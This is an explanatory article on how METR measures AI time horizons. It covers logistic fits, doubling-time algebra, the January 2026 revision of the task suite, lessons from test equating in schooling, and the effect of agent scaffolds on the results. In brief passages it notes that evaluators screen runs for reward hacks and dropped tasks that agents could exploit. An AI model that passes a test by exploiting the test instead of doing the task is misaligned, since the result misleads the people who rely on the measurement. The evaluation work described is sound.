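# Keeping AI time-horizon measurements comparable when the tasks and the agent software change

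## How a time horizon is measured, and what makes two readings comparable

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it has a stated chance, usually 50%, of completing successfully. Task length is measured by how long human experts need to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has reported it for leading models since. Those horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises progress with a doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double.

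Forecasters extend the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI systems will manage week-long or month-long projects, and a modest change in the doubling time can shift such a forecast by years. Since March 2025, METR has changed its tasks, its human timings, the software that runs the models, its scoring and its statistics. The latest change came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added a suite of longer tasks. Any of these changes can alter a model's measured time horizon even if the model stays the same.

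### From tasks to a curve

METR researcher David Rein explained why the group wanted a new measure in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A typical benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models fail most of it at first and solve most of it a few years later, so comparing the AI of 2017 with that of 2025 means comparing results from different benchmarks intuitively. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts very easy and very hard ones on the same scale.

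*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, which take from one minute to thirty hours, come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. One HCAST task, which takes about an hour, is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

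To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no usable timing. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that time may not capture difficulty, since people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as other people multiply two two-digit numbers, yet the equation is plainly harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer olympiad questions that very few people can solve, but still fail at fairly ordinary tasks. He suggested that time, once expertise is set aside, comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative.

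The test runs an AI agent, which is a model together with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, manages its steps and feeds results back to it. The agent works on each task within a limit on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Its success can vary between attempts, so METR runs it several times on each task. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, while *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, lists six. METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, which for the RE-Bench problems is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the agent passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

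METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and fails:

logit p = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

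A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has α/β = 7, so its 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 4.69 and t is about 26 minutes. The same curve predicts 95% success on four-minute tasks and 24% on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues write the curve equivalently, with the 50% horizon h as a parameter in place of α, and a METR note of March 2026 gives the horizon for any success rate p as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). That version uses natural logarithms of time, so the β of 0.6 becomes 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87, and the 80% horizon is again about 26 minutes.

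The curve assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount when task length rises from 3 minutes to 30 as when it rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) drop that assumption and get a different curve from the same kind of data.

A 50% horizon also averages over unlike tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

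### The result of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, included in the current version of the paper, reached 110 minutes in 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up from 2024 on, but few models fell in that period.

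They repeated the analysis with 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter and doubled every 204 days. The stricter standard of success lowered the trend line but left its slope almost unchanged.

Sampling error also affects the level of the trend more than its slope. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain many tasks that are easy for AI systems will lengthen every model's horizon, and one with many hard tasks will shorten it. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any single model.

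A time horizon applies to a particular distribution of tasks. A two-hour horizon from METR means two hours on tasks like METR's, which are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon also depends on who is timed. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, much like a new hire, and someone familiar with the code might need far less time. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa warned that many readers overstate the precision of the estimates. He also explained that a horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace, though it is commonly misread as the time the system can work alone.

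### Five parts that can change

Because a horizon is an output of the whole procedure, METR can alter it without testing a better model. Five parts of the instrument are open to change:

- the tasks that make up the suite;
- the human time assigned to each task;
- the agent setup, which includes the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and the token budget;
- the scoring, including the treatment of reward hacks;
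- the statistical fit, from the weights on the tasks to the shape of the curve.

On a plot of success against task length, new human completion times move the points horizontally, while a new agent setup or scoring rule moves them vertically. New tasks produce new points, and a new fit changes the curve through the existing points.

If a better scaffold adds δ to a model's log-odds of success on every task, the curve moves up and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(δ/β). In the example above, with β = 0.6, a δ of 0.3 raises success on a 128-minute task from 50% to about 57% and lengthens the horizon by 41%, to about three hours. The same δ has less effect on the horizon when the curve is steeper. With β = 1.2, it would lengthen the horizon by only 19%.

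### Which changes affect the doubling time

Suppose that the true horizons of the leading models follow log₂(h) = a + b·d, where d is the release date in months. The doubling time is then 1/b months. If a change in how horizons are measured multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor c, the new line is log₂(c) + a + b·d. The line shifts up or down, but b and the doubling time stay the same, whether c is 1.1 or 10.

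The doubling time moves only when the effect of the change varies with release date. Let the true doubling time be T, and let the instrument have a bias that itself doubles every S months. The two growth rates add up, and the apparent doubling time is

1 / (1/T + 1/S)

If the true doubling time is seven months and the bias grows steadily from 1× to 2× over two years, the measured doubling time is 1/(1/7 + 1/24), or about 5.4 months. True horizons grow 10.8-fold over that period, while measured horizons grow 21.5-fold. A reader who saw only the plot could not tell this from a real acceleration. If the bias instead fell steadily from 1× to 0.5×, the measured doubling time would be about 9.9 months.

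For forecasting, an error in the slope is much worse than an error in the level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, estimates that a tenfold error in the level would shift the predicted arrival of a capability by only about two years. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, which take just under two years at seven months each. The paper projects when a model will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, starting from OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, this takes 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years to the projection, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8.

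A bias can vary with release date even when newer models are treated no differently from older ones, usually because the bias depends on task length. Newer models have longer horizons, so their estimates depend on the long tasks, while older models' estimates depend on the short ones. If the times assigned to tasks are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, but the slope of log horizon against release date is unchanged. If the factor grows with task length, the slope is wrong too. If the assigned times turn each true doubling of task length into γ doublings, they do the same to the horizons, and the apparent doubling time is the true one divided by γ.

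The 2025 paper also computes horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects that comes with estimated completion times. Models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both released in 2024, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected the time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code. Getting to know the code takes up a large share of a short job and a small share of a long one. When METR timed people on six of the SWE-bench tasks, four fixes with a nominal length of 3.9 minutes took 33 minutes on average, while two with a nominal length of two hours took about 132 minutes. The gap between the short and long tasks is therefore two doublings in METR's timings (33 to 132 minutes)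 but almost five in the SWE-bench estimates (3.9 to 120). That is a γ of about 2.5, which would shorten a doubling time of 143 days to 58. Six tasks are little evidence and the two benchmarks differ in other ways, but a distortion of that size is enough to account for the whole difference in doubling times.

The scoring method can also change the measured horizon. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of a pass or a fail, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the horizons of recent models, and probably the slope of the trend as well, because the tasks with graded scores tend to be the longer ones.

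A change that would multiply all horizons by the same factor does so only if METR applies it to all models. Suppose models are released at an even pace over two years, the true doubling time is seven months, and a new scaffold lengthens every horizon by half. If METR uses the scaffold only for the second year's models and leaves the old estimates in place, a line fitted to all the points shows a doubling time of 5.6 months. A line fitted to estimates from two versions of the instrument is a stitched trend.

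The effect of errors in the human times on the published doubling time can be partly tested. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as the algebra predicts for errors that affect all models about equally. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were no data to test whether METR had assigned its stronger people to its harder tasks. If it did, hard tasks would look shorter than they are, γ would be below one, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

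### Linking an old test to a new one

Educational testers have dealt with changing tests for about a century. In *Traditional Equating Methodology*, Kolen (1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 in another, with different questions each time. The students may be better, the questions may be easier, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Equating is the statistical adjustment of scores for such differences in difficulty. After a successful equating, a student can expect the same score whichever version he or she takes.

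Time horizons measured on different task suites may need adjusting before they can be compared, even though they are all in minutes, because how long a task takes people is only loosely related to how hard it is for AI. A two-hour task in a new suite may be easier or harder for models than a two-hour task in the old one. There are two basic ways to find out.

One way to compare two task suites is to run the same models on both. Kolen calls the equivalent for students a single-group design. If the same people average 72 on one form and 77 on the other, the second form is five points easier. Half of them should take the forms in reverse order, because people get tired or improve with practice. A model with fixed weights does neither, so the order doesn't matter. For time horizons, the useful comparison is each model's ratio of new horizon to old. If models with horizons of 10, 40 and 160 minutes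 on the old suite get 15, 60 and 240 on the new one, the ratio is 1.5 for all three and the doubling time doesn't change. If they get 10, 60 and 360, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, and the doubling time falls by more than a fifth.

The main obstacle is that old models may no longer be available. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models by the time of the 2025 paper, so Kwa and colleagues had to test stand-ins that the company advertises as equivalent. A very old model may also fail every task in a suite of long tasks, so that it has no usable horizon there and contributes nothing to the link.

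The alternative is to keep some tasks unchanged in both suites. Old models then need no new runs, because these anchor tasks show how the two groups of models compare. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 out of 100 on the old form of a test and group B averages 77 on the new one. The forms share 20 questions, and A answers 65% of them correctly while B answers 75%. So B is about ten points stronger but scores only five points higher, which suggests that the new form is about five points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is a considerable simplification and that a proper equating method might reverse the conclusion.

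Anchors work only if they resemble the whole test. Kolen shows this with two equally able groups. Group A gets 70% on one type of question and 80% on the other, and group B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both average 75%. If three quarters of the shared questions are of the type that suits B, then B scores 77.5% on them and A scores 72.5%, so B wrongly appears stronger. Short anchor tasks would cause a similar problem in a time-horizon suite. The newest models solve nearly all of them, so the results reveal little about how those models compare on tasks that take many hours.

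The reference chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists six requirements for calling an adjustment an equating. Both tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Test-takers should have no reason to prefer one test over the other. The conversion must work in both directions and be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. Moses treats these as ideals that no real test meets perfectly. For horizons, the last requirement amounts to the rule on slopes. If old and new models yield different conversion factors between two suites, switching suites changes the doubling time.

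Equal conditions means the same instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids, which for an AI agent means the same scaffold, budget and treatment of reward hacks. METR's January 2026 revision changed the agent software and also the task set, which went from 170 tasks to 228. When both change together, the total effect on a model's horizon mixes the two causes unless someone also varies them one at a time. Adding much longer tasks also makes the first requirement harder to meet. The closest case in school testing is what Kolen calls vertical scaling, which places tests for different grades on one scale to follow a child's growth. The results are loosely comparable, but the tests are not interchangeable, because equating can correct for differences in difficulty but not in content.

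Reusing identical questions may not keep results comparable if the context around them changes. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks the performance of American schoolchildren, found large unexplained drops in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that officials withheld the trend, tested again in 1988 and concluded that most of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They ended their analysis with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." METR cannot follow this advice for long, because models eventually solve nearly every task in a fixed suite, and the suite can then no longer be used to distinguish between them. More practically, the officials also recommended using new questions for long-range trends only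 after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

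## New and retired tasks: the January 2026 revision of METR's suite

In January 2026 METR replaced the 170-task suite of the 2025 paper, which it calls Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). For models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days on TH1 and every 131 days on TH1.1. METR also switched to different agent software in the same release, but it attributes only a small part of the changes in results to the switch.

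The old suite had too few hard tasks. Most of its tasks take people eight hours or less, and leading models could complete many of these by late 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). When a model fails few tasks, the data give little information about how its success rate falls on longer ones. On TH1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On TH1.1, the estimate is 320 minutes and the interval runs from 170 to 729. Estimates for other models gained less precision. GPT-5's upper bound is about four times its lower bound on both suites, and for two versions of GPT-4 the interval became slightly wider relative to the estimate.

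### What METR added, removed and repaired

All 73 added tasks come from HCAST. METR had left them out of the 2025 paper, but they had since passed METR's quality checks. METR also removed 15 tasks. The composition of the new suite, given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), implies that these were 13 HCAST tasks and two of the seven RE-Bench problems. Of the 53 tasks METR altered, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The tasks that METR removed or redefined generally had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack.

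The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The increase kept the suite useful for a few more months at most. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), leading models had nearly saturated TH1.1 as well, and METR needed even longer tasks to measure stronger models.

Repairing tasks and adding tasks affect the meaning of a time horizon differently. Fixing a scoring program that rejects correct solutions corrects an error in every horizon that depends on the task, while adding a sound task changes the mix of work that the horizon averages over. METR made both changes at once and published one new estimate per model. Refitting the horizons on the 155 surviving tasks in their repaired form, without the 73 new ones, could separate the two effects.

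### The tasks that stayed the same

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and altered 53, so 102 went into TH1.1 unchanged. These make up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one, and they could serve as anchor tasks. Of the altered tasks, 13 changed only in their human time, which moves them on the time axis. Both suites therefore give a model the same test on 115 tasks.

Many of these anchors are of little use for comparing recent models. Both suites contain 66 SWAA tasks, which take people only seconds, and recent horizon estimates moved by less than 10% when METR dropped them all. If METR altered none of the SWAA tasks, which seems likely given the defects it was fixing, only 36 of the unchanged tasks take a minute or longer. TH1 had 104 tasks of that length and TH1.1 has 162.

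No one appears to have published a trend on the 102 unchanged tasks alone. METR's announcement compares only the complete suites, and later statistical work, such as that of Nguyen and Fithian, uses all 228 tasks of TH1.1. The trend could be calculated from the data for both suites, which METR has put in a public repository. A doubling time close to 165 days on the unchanged tasks would mean that the new and altered tasks in TH1.1 account for the faster trend. If it were close to 131 days, the 68 tasks that METR removed or altered would account for the slower trend in the old suite. The estimate would be imprecise, with perhaps 36 informative tasks, but using the same runs on both sides of the comparison would remove a good deal of noise.

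### Models that METR could not or did not run again

METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold because they cannot call tools the way newer models do. METR also skipped models that were far behind the leaders at release, since including them would hardly have affected the trend.

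METR ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but had to use its old agent software. Without those runs, the new series would lack both models, including its earliest measurement of GPT-4. A laboratory that plans to change its test can preserve part of the comparison between old and new results by running models on the new tasks before the models are withdrawn. Models that have already been withdrawn can't be measured again, so only their old estimates remain.

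The missing re-runs may matter less for GPT-2 than they seem to. Its two-second horizon depends on the SWAA tasks, and the new suite has as many of these as the old one. GPT-2 would also almost certainly fail the 73 added tasks, since HCAST tasks take at least a minute. This argument is weaker for models whose horizons were approaching the length of the shortest HCAST tasks.

METR now shows the two series separately on its time-horizon page. The TH1 series ends with models from November 2025, and METR has measured later ones, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Mythos Preview, only on TH1.1.

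### Older models went down and newer ones went up

METR's announcement lists old and new estimates side by side for seven models. The numbers in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
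| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

The horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell, while those of all five models from 2025 rose. If the new suite had been uniformly easier or harder, all seven horizons would have moved by about the same factor.

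The new tasks produce this pattern even when the agent software stays the same. On METR's new software, o3's horizon rose from 78 minutes with the old tasks to 119 with the new ones, while the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, fell from 6 minutes to 5. On the old software, o3 rose from 94 minutes to 116 and GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed on either. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ran on the old software both times, so its 35% fall comes from the tasks and random variation between runs.

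Changing a few tasks can greatly shift a short horizon such as GPT-4's. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each TH1.1 task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's success rate can therefore fall slowly over this range, with no sharp drop through 50% to fix its horizon. When they fitted a curve that allows for the flat stretch, the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals.

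Even on METR's own curve, the 57% drop in the November 2023 GPT-4's time horizon is a moderate change in success rate. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, reducing the horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 lowers the model's success rate on 8.5-minute tasks from 50% to about 32%.

TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, as *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out a month before the revision. Most of the 2025 models' horizons fell in that range, which is another reason they depended on few tasks. GPT-5's old estimate, for example, was 138 minutes.

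TH1.1 is still sensitive to a handful of tasks. METR recalculated the 50% horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from excluding its high scores on the five RE-Bench problems that remain in TH1.1. METR found no sign that the model had memorised these problems, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimates, often a factor of two in either direction.

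### What happened to the doubling time

METR published doubling times for three periods, with intervals for some of them. The last column converts each into growth per year.

| Models released | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) | Growth per year, TH1 and TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 [162–223] | 196.5 (stitched) | 3.6× and 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 [129–211] | 130.8 [107–161] | 4.6× and 6.9× |
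| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 10× and 17× |

The TH1 doubling time for the whole period is slightly shorter than the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues report, because the series included more models by January 2026.

The near-perfect agreement since 2019 is less reassuring than it looks because the TH1 and TH1.1 trends share their first three points. METR had no new estimates for models from before 2023, so it joined the TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the TH1.1 estimates for later models.

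Those early points largely determine the slope. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled 13.1 times by the old estimate and 13.2 times by the new one, so the 11% rise for Opus 4.5 changes the doubling time between these two models by about 1%. Lowering GPT-4's estimate also has little effect on the slope, because March 2023 is fairly close to the middle of the period. The lower estimate does make the line fit less well, and METR did find that the stitched trend was slightly less linear than the old one.

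The comparison for models since 2023 is more informative, because every point on the new line is a new estimate. The doubling time fell by 21%, from 165.3 to 130.8 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which slightly understates the change. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so the measured rate rose by 26% (165.3/130.8 = 1.26). For models since 2024, the doubling time fell by 19%, so the rate rose by 23%.

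A rough check of the doubling time uses only the first and last models of the period, GPT-4 (March 2023) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which are 986 days apart. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes, which is 5.74 doublings, or one every 172 days. On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.52 doublings, or one every 151 days. By this measure, the doubling time is only 12% shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1.

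The full regression shows a larger change because it also uses the models in between. The November 2023 GPT-4 fell further than the March version, and o3 and GPT-5 rose further than Opus 4.5. These shifts steepen the line, and a calculation from the two end points misses them. METR's two regressions also use slightly different sets of models, but this doesn't seem to have contributed to the gap. A least-squares line through the seven models in the table above, all measured on both suites, again shows a 21% drop in doubling time, from about 174 days on TH1 to about 138 on TH1.1.

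About three quarters of the apparent speedup in this seven-model line comes from lower horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions. If only the other five models' horizons had been revised, the doubling time would have fallen only from 174 days to 163. Both GPT-4 versions were more than two years old, and their horizons are in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found horizons hardest to estimate.

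### A different mix of tasks, or chance?

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend on them is slightly different too. It regards this as a natural result of enlarging a suite without strict rules for what goes in. The 2025 paper described its tasks in general terms, as covering skills needed for research and software engineering, and many different collections would fit that description. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. It also says the revision showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

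On this explanation, TH1.1 stretches the scale, so two models that were one doubling apart on TH1 are on average about 1.26 doublings apart on TH1.1. This could happen if the added tasks that take a few minutes are harder for AI than the old ones of that length, or if the added long tasks are easier than the old long ones. Repairs could also contribute, because fixing a scoring program that rejects correct work raises the success rate only of models that can do the work correctly, which on long tasks means the newest ones. METR has not said which effect was largest.

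The difference could also be due to chance. METR notes that 131 days is just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. However, 165 days is outside the TH1.1 interval of 107 to 161 days. METR also cautions about using the intervals for this comparison. It calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, so they indicate how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. But TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks, and bad luck in the shared tasks would shift both estimates in the same direction. The two estimates should therefore agree more closely than the intervals suggest.

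The size of this effect depends on how strongly the errors of the two estimates are correlated. In natural logarithms, the intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.126 for TH1 and 0.104 for TH1.1, and the gap between 165 and 131 days is 0.234. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.163 and the gap would be 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. The gap rises to 2.0 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.6 at 0.7. Resampling the shared tasks together for both suites would give the actual correlation. Since the overlap is large, a real difference between the suites seems more likely than the published intervals alone imply.

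The 21% fall in the doubling time is also more than twice as large as any change ErnestScribbler got from errors in the human times.

### Did the revision show tenfold growth a year?

Some readers took TH1.1 as confirmation that AI progress had sped up dramatically. They believed that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. The 2025 paper had offered only tentative evidence of such a change, based on a few models.

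However, time horizons for models since 2024 were already growing tenfold a year on the old suite, TH1, with a doubling time of 109 days. On TH1.1 they grow 17-fold a year. Moving from the stitched long-run trend to the TH1.1 trend since 2024 raises the rate from 1.9 doublings a year to 4.1. About two thirds of that increase comes from looking only at recent models, which is also possible with the old tasks, and the rest comes from the change of suite.

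Others had noticed the faster growth before the revision. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated doubling times on METR's tasks of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. This speed-up is much smaller than a move from threefold to tenfold growth, and he estimated it from the same suite.

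The choice of starting point explains much of the disagreement. On TH1, the November 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, had 9.2 minutes. A trend that begins with 2024 models therefore leaves out a period of little growth. The horizon doubled every 113 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, but every 147 days if the trend starts with the November 2023 GPT-4. Because there are so few leading models, including or excluding those six months changes the doubling time by more than the new suite did.

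TH1.1 also cannot provide independent confirmation, because it shares most of its tasks with TH1 and tests many of the same models. Any peculiarity of METR's tasks that favours recent models is likely to be present in both. Evidence from other tests is more useful. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a clear acceleration in several measures around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Epoch cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

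A faster recent trend might not continue, either. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to the TH1.1 data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

In a straight-line forecast made in January 2026, the choice of suite mattered less than the year from which the trend was measured. If the trend since 2023 continued from Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in March 2028 on TH1 and in September 2027 on TH1.1. With the trend since 2024, the dates become June 2027 and February 2027. Switching to TH1.1 moves the date four to six months earlier, compared with seven to nine months for using the trend since 2024.

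## New agent software: from Vivaria to Inspect, and to Claude Code and Codex

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it also replaced Vivaria, the platform it had built in 2023 to run them, with Inspect. Inspect is open-source software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. On the old tasks, the switch moved individual horizons by up to 35%, some up and some down, but on the new tasks it made almost no difference. METR also tried two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no clear gain from either. Token budgets can matter more than the choice of agent software. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, a larger budget lengthened the horizons and shortened the doubling time.

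### Four scaffolds

METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic describes four scaffolds in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, a note that METR (2026) published in February.

ReAct is a bare loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several copies propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR first wrote Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, though Jurkovic thinks it suits reasoning models in general.

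Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also optimised these tools for their own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one model family.

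### How METR sets up a model

Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold, which may be one of these four or another, and to fix failures caused by the set-up. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards it looks for reward hacks and checks that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and METR has to restart runs.

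METR chooses the scaffold on one set of tasks and measures the horizon on another, which avoids an upward bias. Suppose four scaffolds work equally well for a model, and each measured horizon has a random error of about 20%. A tester who ran the whole suite in all four and published the best result would overstate the horizon by about 20% on average. If testers tried more scaffolds on each new generation of models, this overstatement would grow and the doubling time would look too short.

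### Five models on two platforms

METR ran five models on the old TH1 tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to measure the effect of switching platforms. The scaffolds and prompts changed along with the underlying software, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all three. The numbers in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
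| GPT-4o | 9.2 [4.2–18.1] | 6.0 [2.8–12.4] | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [29–94] | 59 [27–114] | +5% |
| o3 | 94 [49–171] | 78 [39–150] | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 [56–247] | 164 [71–437] | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [104–1,285] | 270 [106–1,258] | −7% |

Each Inspect estimate is well inside the Vivaria interval, but this is a weak test because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both platforms ran the same tasks. METR therefore also ran a paired t-test for each model. The test calculates the difference between the model's scores on the two platforms for each task, then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Comparing scores within each task removes the effect of task difficulty.

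GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference. With five tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or more significant results only about 2% of the time, so the platform probably affected at least one of the two OpenAI models. METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, but it did not know why they scored higher on Vivaria.

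Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% even though its scores did not change significantly. TH1 has so few tasks near that length that different outcomes on a handful of them could account for the rise.

METR also compared the platforms task by task. Average scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but the difference was significant for only three. About four of the 82 tasks would be expected to show a significant difference by chance, so there is little sign that switching platforms broke or fixed particular tasks. METR examined the outliers and found nothing systematic.

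Three of the models also ran the new TH1.1 tasks on both platforms. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 17% lower on Inspect than on Vivaria, but on the new tasks it was 3% higher. Either much of the earlier difference was due to chance, or it came from tasks that METR has since removed or repaired.

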